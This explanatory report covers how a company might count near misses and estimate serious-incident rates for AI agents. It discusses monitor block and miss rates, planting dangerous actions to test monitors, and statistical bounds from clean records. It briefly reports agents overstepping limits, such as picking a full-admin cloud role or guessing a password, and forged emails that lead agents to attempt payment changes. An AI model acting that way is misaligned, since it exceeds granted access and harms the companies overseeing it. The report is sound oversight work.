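The third agent had to set up read-only access to billing data, but chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Granting that role would have led to a loss only if someone then misused it or made a mistake with it. Wei and Heim distinguish incidents and near misses, which are events, from the conditions that make them possible. The role is one of those conditions, so a company could record it under excess privilege rather than as a near miss.

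Other definitions are broader. According to *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026), the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity includes any event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not materialise. The paper sorts near misses into four types, depending on whether a person or a system averted the harm, and whether by acting or by not acting. One of its examples is an employee who deletes a suspected phishing email. A company that counted every such email would mostly measure how much spam it receives.

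The same event can also be both an incident and a near miss for something worse, so a record that allows only one label would leave out part of what happened. In 2016 thieves tried to take nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh Bank. Van Steen and colleagues recount how an employee at Deutsche Bank noticed "fandation" instead of "foundation" in a payment instruction and asked about it. The question exposed the fraud and prevented further losses of about $850–870 million, but the thieves had already got some of the money.

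In the invented company, the count varies by a factor of 14 depending on the definition used. The figures below continue the example in which one monitor checks every consequential action and blocks any it flags.

| Actions in the month | Number |
|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 100,000 |
| Blocked by the monitor | 483 |
| Blocked and dangerous | 83 |
| Blocked and dangerous, with no further safeguard | 6 |

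A second safeguard, such as a backup or a second approval for payments, covered the other 77 dangerous actions. The company would report 83 near misses under the EU's definition and six under the one used here. Six is more than the average of about three a month in the company's earlier yearly figures, but its monitors then checked only 70% of consequential actions.

The monitor also missed 17 dangerous actions. Any that did no harm were near misses too, and arguably came closer to causing damage, since only luck or a later safeguard prevented it.

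### Why most blocks are routine

The coding tool Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, uses a model to review some of its agent's actions before they run. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the model blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. If the invented company's monitor blocked 4% of its 100,000 consequential actions, it would block 4,000 actions a month. At least 3,900 of those would be harmless, since the example contains only 100 dangerous actions.

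A real company's share of useful blocks could be higher. Cursor's model reviews only a small share of actions, because allowlists and sandboxes (closed-off environments) already handle many routine commands. Still, most blocks seem to be ordinary corrections. The model returns a reason for its decision to the agent, which can often narrow the action or choose another tool. Only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

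Gomes and McPeak add that some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The product had changed, and the two percentages may have different denominators, so the drop to 4% does not show that these customers' agents became ten times safer.

Gusto's figure of about 10% is the share of sessions with at least one block, while Cursor's 4% is a share of checked actions, so the two aren't comparable. To decide which blocks were near misses, someone has to judge whether each blocked action was dangerous and what would have happened without the block.

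### The accident triangle

A company can detect a change in its incident rate sooner by counting near misses as well as serious incidents, because near misses are more common. Suppose a company averages six near misses a month and one serious incident a year, and then both rates double. An average month now has 12 near misses, and at the old rate only about one month in 50 would have had 12 or more. An average year now has two serious incidents, but at the old rate about one year in four would have had two or more.

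The near-miss rate can indicate changes in the rate of serious incidents only if the two rise and fall together. The best-known version of that claim comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance official, whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) gave a ratio of 300 accidents without injury to 29 minor injuries and one major injury. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many took it to mean that reducing accidents without injury would reduce major injuries in proportion.

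Heinrich's ratio described accidents of the same kind, which is a narrower claim than the popular one. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have pointed out that the records behind it are no longer available to check. In 1969 Frank Bird used a large set of industrial accident reports and interviews to arrive at 600 near misses for each serious injury, twice Heinrich's figure. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, a ratio of at least 82 to one. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These ratios depend on what people counted and how readily they reported it, so a company can't just divide its own near-miss count by one of them.

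The mix of minor and serious events also changes over time. US pilots report near midair collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which grades them by hazard. In the top grade, "critical", chance rather than anything the pilot did prevented a collision, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics explains. Its table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012), gives these figures:

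| Year | All reports | Critical | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 568 | 118 | 21% |
| 1990 | 454 | 74 | 16% |
| 1999 | 257 | 28 | 11% |
| 2001 | 211 | 37 | 18% |
| 2005 | 138 | 14 | 10% |

Between 1999 and 2001, the total number of near misses reported by pilots fell by 18%, while the number of critical reports rose from 28 to 37. That rise is small enough to be chance. Over the whole period covered by the data, the critical share halved. However, pilots report voluntarily, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that the numbers may not be representative.

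A fixed ratio of minor to serious events is unlikely for agents because the two can have different causes. If a company halves its near misses by stopping its coding agents from deleting test files, the risk of a forged email changing a supplier's bank details stays the same. Near misses are a more plausible guide to incidents within one kind of work with the same safeguards. A company could therefore compare payment near misses with payment incidents, but it should be wary of applying one ratio to everything its agents do.

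### Precursor analysis

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor core, rather than assuming a fixed ratio. Its analysts call the closer ones precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. For an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the probability of core damage given the event and any accompanying equipment failures. If equipment was merely out of order, they estimate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it was unavailable.

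The second calculation would suit the over-broad cloud role in Anthropic's example, because the role is dangerous for as long as it exists. A role left in place for six months should normally get more weight than one removed the same afternoon.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the threshold for most precursors at a probability of one in a million. It calls an event "important" from one in 10,000 and "significant" from one in 1,000. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from nuclear plants in 2024. Screening removed 141, and analysis of the other 24 identified nine precursors. An inspection finding was the tenth precursor.

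To get a yearly index, the NRC adds the probabilities and divides the sum by the number of years of reactor operation, so a rare, dangerous event can outweigh dozens of minor ones. A fault that lasted several years counts in each of those years. Hunter reports 74 precursors for 2015–2024, two of which made up about 65% of the total risk. According to the NRC, a single event at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 accounted for about 24% of the risk from 292 precursors over the 20 years to 2018.

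The weights can differ greatly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC estimated that another fire disabling as much equipment as the 1975 Browns Ferry fire would have a 39% chance of causing core damage. Workers at Browns Ferry had prevented that damage with improvised repairs that one mistake could have undone. A simple count would give that fire the same weight as a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of core damage.

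Counts and risk can also move in opposite directions. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) lists 169 precursors for 1969–1979 and 58 for 1980–1981, selected using the same criteria, so the yearly number did not fall. But the estimated frequency of severe core damage dropped from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years because the later events were less dangerous.

Analysts studied 1984 and 1985 in parallel with the same models. The number of precursors rose from 48 to 63, while the number with a probability of at least one in 10,000 fell from 17 to 10. Even these counts don't show which year was safer, because one event in 1985 had a probability between 1% and 10% and may have carried more risk than all 48 events in 1984 combined.

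### Two months compared

At the invented company, a near miss's weight is the chance that the same event would lead to a serious incident if it happened again. For the six blocked actions, there was no further safeguard after the monitor. If each action would have caused serious harm had the monitor missed it, its weight is the monitor's miss rate for that kind of action.

Suppose five of the six near misses were obvious deletions of production data, which the monitor misses 1% of the time. The sixth was an ambiguous change to a supplier's bank details, and the monitor misses 20% of such changes. In another month, the company has 20 near misses, all of a kind that the monitor misses 0.5% of the time.

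| | Near misses and weights | Expected serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 5 × 1% + 1 × 20% | 0.25 |
| Second month | 20 × 0.5% | 0.10 |

The second month has more than three times as many near misses but less than half the risk. The bank-details case alone accounts for 0.20 of the first month's 0.25, so that is where the company should look for a second safeguard.

The result is an expected number of serious incidents, not a forecast for a particular month. If the first month's near misses were repeated many times, they would lead to an average of one serious incident in every four repetitions. The sum leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. To compare months with different amounts of work, the company would divide the sum by the number of consequential actions, as the NRC divides by reactor-years.

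### Where the weights would come from

The NRC has risk models of the plants, based on decades of operating experience. According to Sattison, its first analysts estimated the chance that a safety function would fail by dividing its recorded failures by the number of times it had been tested or needed. They also allowed for the chance that operators would correct the failure. A company that runs agents could make a similar estimate by planting dangerous actions of each kind and counting how many the monitor misses.

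The resulting weights would be imprecise. If the monitor missed 2 of 10 planted changes to bank details, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. With the other five weights unchanged, the first month's total could range from 0.08 to 0.61. At the lower end, the first month would have carried less risk than the second. The small weights are even harder to establish, since telling a miss rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes thousands of trials.

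The weights add information only if they differ between kinds of event. Weighting every event by the monitor's overall miss rate of 17% gives about 1.0 expected serious incidents for the first month and 3.4 for the second, which again ranks the months by their raw counts.

Repeating the monitor's decision takes less work than planting new cases. Gomes and McPeak ran the same test cases several times and took mixed results, such as six runs allowed and four blocked, as a sign of an unclear policy. If a blocked action from the live system gave the same result, the block was largely luck, and the weight should be about 60%. But repeated runs measure only the monitor's consistency on one exact case. A monitor that blocks that case ten times out of ten may still miss the next forged email, which an attacker will have worded differently.

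For other near misses, the weights depend mostly on judgement. If a colleague happened to have a copy of a deleted file, the company has to guess how often colleagues keep copies, and if a clerk noticed a wrong account number, how often a busy clerk would miss one. Two people should make these estimates separately, and the report should show both.

The company can roughly check the weights over several years. If a typical month's weights add up to 0.25, it should expect about three serious incidents a year. If it has far fewer, the weights are probably too high, or serious incidents are going unnoticed.

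Broad bands such as "about 1 in 5", "about 1 in 100" and "less than 1 in 1,000" reflect this uncertainty better than exact percentages. They still distinguish the bank-details case from a blocked deletion that the monitor almost never misses.

### Four explanations of a rise

If the company's near misses rise from six one month to 20 the next, the agents may simply have done more work. If consequential actions also rose, from 100,000 to about 333,000, the rate is still six per 100,000. The company should make this comparison for each kind of work, because payments may have tripled while the total number of actions hardly changed.

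A more sensitive monitor would also find more near misses. To test this, the company can run the old and new versions on the earlier month's stored actions and have people judge the additional flags. If the new version finds about 20 near misses in that month too, the change in monitor accounts for the rise. The reviewers have to apply the same policy to both versions. When Cursor's developers changed the categories of behaviour that their model should recognise, they had to relabel or rebuild their test set to avoid testing the new model against old rules.

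The rate may have risen because employees have become more willing to report. If so, staff reports will have risen without a matching rise in the events that software records automatically. If the monitor still logs six near misses and the other 14 come from employees after the company promised not to punish anyone, the agents have probably not changed. To confirm this, the company can search logs from before and after the promise for events that staff could have reported, then compare the share they reported in each period.

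Finally, the agents may be behaving worse, perhaps after an update to the model or its tools. The company can give the old and new versions the same tasks in a test environment and count the dangerous attempts, using the same monitor and rules for both. In production, it could update half of the agents doing similar work and compare them with the rest. If near misses rise in both halves, the update is not the cause. A wave of hostile emails, for example, would affect both halves, and the company could check for one in the content its agents read.

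More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A new model may take on more work and make riskier choices, and it may be deployed in the same week as a new monitor. Changing one thing at a time makes the later figures much easier to interpret.

A fall in near misses needs the same checks. After the US government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA often cited a decline in reports of near midair collisions. The Congressional Research Service (1987) considered the reports "somewhat suspect" as a measure of safety because they were subjective. The FAA changed its reporting procedure in 1985, and that year's total was 758, a third more than in 1980. Air traffic and pilots' behaviour may also have changed, so we can't tell from the totals alone how much of the increase came from the new procedure.

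### Why voluntary reports can't give a rate

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report events in which they believe safety was at risk. Wei and Heim note that the system has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s. Yet the FAA says the data should generally not be used "to determine distributions or trends".

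An unknown share of events goes unreported. Some people have never heard of the reporting system, and others don't think the event was serious enough to report. This share varies between groups, so if mechanics send fewer reports than pilots, they may have had fewer close calls or been less interested in reporting them. A safety campaign could raise the number of reports without changing the number of events.

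The system also gives people a reason to report that has little to do with how dangerous an event was. The FAA offers limited immunity from penalties to those who report within ten days, so people who may have broken a rule have more to gain from reporting. The FAA says reports made for self-protection are becoming the exception.

The details are uncertain too. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. A company that asks its employees how much data an agent nearly leaked could expect similar errors and should check the answers against its logs.

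The reports are still useful. The FAA recommends them for identifying hazards and accident precursors, and one detailed account may be enough for that. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* found useful lessons in a set of 50 drone reports, while repeating NASA's warning that such a set can't show how common a problem is. Similarly, one engineer's description of an agent that guessed a password can reveal a missing control, even if the company doesn't know how often agents do this.

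Analysts can estimate a total from voluntary reports if someone has measured what share of events gets reported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. If that share is stable, analysts could correct the count for unreported collisions. A company could estimate its own share by comparing staff reports with its logs, using the two-list method described earlier.

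Compulsory reporting removes some of the bias. US nuclear plants must report certain events, inspectors work on site, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". But he advised against drawing overall risk trends from the programme's reports up to 1997, because its selection criteria and risk models had changed so often. An agent's logs are also less biased than staff reports, but their trends can be hard to interpret for the same reason, since a company may change its monitor several times a year.

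### When a near miss reassures people

Even a correct near-miss rate can lead to a bad decision if readers take near misses as proof of safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure, even though only chance separated the near miss from the failure.

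In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt the situation was less dangerous but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This suggests that a probability printed in a monthly report may not correct readers' feeling of safety.

How people respond to a near miss depends on whether it did visible harm. In an experiment about an approaching hurricane, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who learned of an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who had no such information. A near miss with obvious negative consequences did not have this effect. General willingness to take risks was the same in each group, but participants who learned of a harmless near miss were more optimistic. Most blocked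 actions by agents cause no damage, so they are the kind of near miss most likely to reassure people.

An earlier study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin attributes the difference to how people interpret near misses (abstract in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). People who see them as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate later dangers and take more risks. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health specialists, says the research is "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them.

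A near miss can make people more cautious about cybersecurity. CybSafe's *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* summarises an experiment in which a previous near miss made people significantly more likely to choose the safer response when the options were presented as gains. Investors, however, seem to find near misses reassuring. Van Steen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which investors valued a company's shares more highly after a near miss with ransomware than when no attack had taken place.

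The investors may have had a point. If a safeguard stopped the attack, the near miss is some evidence that the safeguard works, whereas Dillon and Tinsley studied near misses that ended well by chance. But this evidence is limited. The invented company's 83 correct blocks show that its monitor can catch dangerous actions, but that count leaves out the 17 it missed.

Managers can influence how people interpret near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research on two decades of anomalies in unmanned NASA missions. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, rather than pass them off as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the project's importance. This is a correlation within one organisation, and other things may have changed at the same time.

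The wording of a monthly report may also matter. "The monitor blocked an unauthorised payment change" sounds like a success. It would be more informative to report that a forged email led an agent to attempt the change, that no second approval was required, and that the monitor misses about one in five such changes in tests.

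## What can be concluded from months without a serious incident?

A month without a serious incident is weak evidence of safety. How much it shows depends on how many actions the agents took, whether anyone would have noticed an incident, and whether the same agents will be running next month.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every consequential action has the same small probability p of causing a serious incident, and that the outcome of one action doesn't affect any other. The chance that n actions in a row cause no incident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is about e^(−pn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

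e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

When no events have occurred in n observations, the rule of three gives 3 ÷ n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the event rate. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no events would have been less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 ÷ n, because that probability also depends on what one believed beforehand.

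| Clean period at the invented company | Consequential actions | Upper bound per 100,000 actions | Serious incidents a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 100,000 | 3 | 36 |
| One quarter | 300,000 | 1 | 12 |
| One year | 1,200,000 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Five years | 6,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

So even after a clean year, the company can't rule out a rate of about three serious incidents a year.

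Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some side effects look more common than they are. A company would have the same problem if it ranked its teams by their upper bounds. A team whose agents took only 1,000 actions has an upper bound of 3 per 1,000, a hundred times the company's monthly figure, because there is so little evidence about that team.

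The rule also assumes that any incident would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the invented company notices only half of its serious incidents, a year with none on record is consistent with up to six, not three.

### How long a change takes to show

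The Poisson model gives the probability of each possible number of events when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is m events a month, the probability of exactly k events in a month is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, and the probability of none is e^(−m).

The company's weighted near misses gave an estimate of 0.25 serious incidents a month. At that rate, 78% of months would have none. If the rate doubled to 0.5, 61% of months would still have none, so a single month without a serious incident is only weak evidence that the rate is the lower one.

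The table shows how long the company would have to count before it could expect to detect various changes. Each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least about an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| Change in the monthly rate | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents rise tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5 | 2 months |
| Serious incidents double, from 0.25 to 0.5 | About 36 months |
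| Serious incidents halve, from 0.25 to 0.125 | More than 6 years |
| Near misses double, from 6 to 12 | Within 2 months |

Over 36 months, the company expects nine serious incidents at the old rate, or 18 if the rate doubles. If it treats 15 or more as a sign of change, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of detecting the doubling. Near misses accumulate 24 times as fast, so in just two months the company expects 12 at the old rate, or 24 if the rate doubles. A threshold of 19 near misses gives it an 87% chance of detecting the change.

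As with the accident triangle, near misses are informative as a faster signal only if they rise and fall with serious incidents. When a safeguard weakens, the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions, and the monitor, which is the last safeguard, blocks 90 and misses 10. If its miss rate doubles, it blocks 80 and misses 20. Near misses, which are the blocked actions, have then fallen by 11%, while harmful actions have doubled.

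Disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, give developers of driverless cars a similar fast signal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues against using the disengagement rate as a safety indicator, because drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes fail to recognise a danger. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and become slower to intervene when they should.

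Zhao and colleagues also object to extrapolating a falling trend. Even if disengagements have fallen for years, the latest update may have made the car more dangerous, and a forecast based on the trend would not reveal this until the next failure. The same objection applies when a company installs a new model after a year in which near misses fell.

### Charts of the gaps between incidents

A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that show how much it would normally vary by chance. The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so at 0.25 incidents a month the upper limit is 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.75 and the lower limit is negative. A month with one incident is therefore within the limits, and so is any number of clean months, because a count can't fall below zero. In a Quality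 Digest example about spills, the average is 0.145 and the upper limit is 1.289, so a single spill is within the limits even though it is almost seven times the average.

The textbook chapter *SPC Charts for Rare Events* suggests plotting the gap between events, measured in time or in opportunities for an event. For agents, this can be the number of consequential actions since the last serious incident. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, an article about anaesthesia, points out that such a count doesn't reset at the end of each month, so it may reveal a change sooner.

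*Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (Fang, Khoo and Lee, 2013) reviews the mathematics. If events follow the Poisson model with an average gap of θ, the chance that a gap is shorter than x is 1 − e^(−x ÷ θ). At the invented company, one incident every four months means an average gap of 400,000 actions. By chance, one gap in 20 will be shorter than about 20,500 actions and one in 20 will be longer than 1.2 million. The upper limit, which again matches the rule of three, is about a year of actions, so a year without an incident is just long enough to suggest, at the 5% level, that the rate has fallen below 0.25 a month.

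A single gap between incidents is not a sensitive test for a rise in the incident rate. If the rate doubles, only about 10% of gaps will be shorter than the 5% lower limit of 20,500 actions. The sum of several gaps is a more sensitive test. For four gaps, the 5% lower limit is 546,500 actions, and about 29% of sums would fall below it after a doubling.

Suppose the company has eight serious incidents in just under two years:

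| Incidents | Consequential actions since the previous incident | Sum of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 610,000; 240,000; 520,000; 330,000 | 1,700,000 |
| 5 to 8 | 160,000; 120,000; 110,000; 140,000 | 530,000 |

No month has more than one incident, so a monthly chart shows nothing unusual. Each gap is also within the limits on its own. But the second sum is below 546,500, which would happen less than 5% of the time at the old rate, so the company has a reason to investigate.

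Fang and colleagues note that charts based on a running average or a cumulative sum usually detect small and moderate changes faster than a chart of single gaps. According to SAS's *The RAREEVENTS Procedure*, any chart of gaps also requires that opportunities for an event stay roughly constant over time and that events not come in clusters. Measuring gaps in actions instead of days largely keeps opportunities constant, provided the mix of work stays similar. Clusters are harder to avoid, since one faulty update can cause five incidents in an afternoon. It would be better to plot those as one point and report the number of incidents separately.

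### Actions are not independent trials

Actions in the same session often succeed or fail together. Suppose the company's 100,000 monthly actions come from 5,000 sessions of 20 actions each, and an agent that misunderstands a request gets the whole session wrong. The company then has only 5,000 independent trials, and a clean month is consistent with a rate of up to three bad sessions a month. Those sessions could contain 60 harmful actions, compared with three if every action were independent.

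*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of workplace agents, accounts for this kind of dependence. It calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its 76 source tasks at random, keeping all the test cases derived from a task together. A company could resample sessions in the same way, or customers if each customer's requests are similar.

Sessions can also depend on each other. If all 200 agents run on the same model and the model misreads one kind of year-end invoice, the 1.1 million actions of the first eleven months don't test that weakness. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyzes an extreme case in which every trial has the same outcome as the first. A system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 then has just under a 99.99% chance of a perfect record, whether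 it goes through ten trials or ten million. In this case, clean trials after the first add no confidence that the failure probability is low.

Their more realistic example starts with an assessor who has only a 5% suspicion that failures cluster. At first, the assessor's confidence grows with each clean trial, much as it would if the trials were independent. But if the assessor interprets the evidence as pessimistically as that suspicion allows, confidence then peaks and eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean record begins to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the check for failures is broken. The coffee-ordering agent's quality gate, which never registered a failure, shows that a broken check is a realistic possibility.

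Unlike the agents' own errors, attacks depend on people who choose when and how to act. A year without a successful prompt injection may mean that the safeguards work or that nobody made a serious attempt. The natural denominator for attacks is the number of attempts, but the company can count only the ones it recognises. Attackers also reuse methods that succeed, so several more incidents may follow the first within days. The rule of three is therefore more useful for the agents' own errors than for attacks.

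### When to restart the clock

Mirto and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, software and workflows change, so a company has to keep renewing its evidence. There is little research on how to do this. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, they placed only 14 under temporal validity, the category that deals with this problem.

If a company restarted its count after every change and changed something every month, it would never have more than one clean month to rely on, so its upper bound on the rate of serious incidents would stay at 3 per 100,000 actions. But if it never restarted the count, it would be using an old model's record as evidence about a new one.

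It makes more sense to restart the count only for the kinds of harm that a change could affect:

| Change | Evidence to restart |
|---|---|
| New model | All of it, since the model influences every decision |
| New payment tool | Payments |
| Permission to email people outside the company | Data leaks |
| A safeguard removed | The harm it used to prevent |
| A permission withdrawn | Usually none, unless agents find a riskier way to do the task |
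| Better detection | None automatically, but the earlier clean months deserve less trust |

To do this, the company needs logs that show which model, tools and permissions an agent had when it acted. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a log for the safety monitor in a driverless car. The log attaches the software version and driving conditions to each decision, so an assessor can select decisions made in comparable circumstances. The paper also shows that if a log omits the type of each failure, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

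Pooling earlier data is reasonable if there is good evidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the company has nine months without a serious incident with one model and three with its successor. The three months alone give an upper bound of 1 per 100,000 actions, while all twelve give 0.25. The report should give both figures and state that the lower one depends on the new model being at least as safe as the old one. Running both models on the same test tasks would help support that assumption.

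### Why operation alone can't establish a very low rate

Software engineers met this problem long before there were AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures shows about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they calculated the chance that a system which has run without failure for a time t₀ will do so for a further time t:

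chance = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a clean year, such an observer should give even odds of another clean year and a 92% chance of a clean month.

Aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By this formula, an observer would have to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years with a single aircraft, to have even odds of a billion more. The requirement wasn't unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

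In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see the first failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The exception is a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days.

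Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. The most frequent faults tend to appear and get fixed first, so each later repair removes less risk. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

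Companies that use agents usually have more modest goals, but even these can be out of reach. To show that its agents cause no more than one serious incident in ten years, or one per 12 million actions, the invented company would need 36 million actions without a serious incident, according to the rule of three. That would take 30 years at its current level of activity. A company a hundred times as active could show the same rate per action in under four months.

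In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had set one numerical limit for all software. What an assessor can show depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, cheap computing had made long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether the test set-up and its pass-or-fail check could be trusted. Simulation can also speed up the search for rare outputs from AI models, but the test results may not reliably predict behaviour in production.

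### Adding prior evidence conservatively

Bayesian inference combines what someone has reason to believe before a test (the prior) with the results. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this approach in principle but thought that strong enough priors were rarely justified. A full prior is also difficult to use in practice because it assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and if the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can defend.

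Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. If θ is the initial confidence in the goal ε, the lowest confidence that the rate is no higher than p after n clean actions is:

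confidence = θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a RAND Corporation calculation for driverless cars. RAND calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same distance. Zhao and colleagues then assumed a design goal 100 times safer than human drivers. The table shows their results and those of the same formula for the invented company, where the claim is no more than 0.25 serious incidents a month and the goal is 100 times lower.

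| Initial confidence that the goal has been met | Fatality-free miles for the cars | Clean consequential actions for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (RAND's method, or the rule of three) | 275 million | 1.2 million (12 months) |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.3 million (3 months) |
| 10% | 476 million | 2.1 million (21 months) |

Strong prior evidence cuts the company's wait from a year to three months, but the company needs evidence to support the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. For example, a hard limit on payments enforced by ordinary software could justify high confidence that the agent won't overspend, but not that it won't leak emails.

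The method also can't support a claim stricter than the original goal, however long the clean record. After a single failure, it can require far more evidence than the classical method. In one of the examples with 90% initial confidence, a claim about the fatality rate after one death required 3.88 billion miles, compared with 243 million by the classical method. The formula also assumes independent trials, so it doesn't account for sessions that fail together.

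A version of the method can show how far earlier evidence still applies after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and its developers then release a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it can support the same claim without further driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The original miles are strong direct evidence about the old version, but they support the new one only through an uncertain comparison between the two. A company that is similarly unsure about a new agent may do better to gather direct evidence about it.

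*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how far a car's safety record in winter can serve as evidence of its safety in summer. The assessor was 90% confident that the car was at least as safe in summer as in winter. In the worst case allowed by the assumptions, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter replaced only about 120 in summer. This ratio shouldn't be applied to agents, because the vehicle stayed the same and the paper left software updates for future work.

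Limited evidence can still justify a limited deployment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. Test flights can't justify confidence in the aircraft type over its whole lifetime, but they may justify flying a small fleet for six months. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for flying a larger fleet over the next six.

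The invented company could introduce a new agent in the same way. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent with 100,000 clean actions has a 91% chance of completing the next 10,000 cleanly, but only an 8% chance of completing the next 1.2 million cleanly. These odds are too low if the company has good prior evidence that the agent is reliable. Without that evidence, the clean record supports a small increase in the agent's work, followed by another review.

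## Do security test results predict risk in production?

Because real incidents are scarce, evidence from production can take years to collect. A company can get results sooner by attacking its own agents in a test and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, such as getting an agent to send out a customer list. A test can run thousands of attempts in a day. But real attackers may use different attacks from the ones the tester chose.

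### One attempt and many attempts

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this is about 1% after 10 attempts, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker may well make 1,000 attempts.

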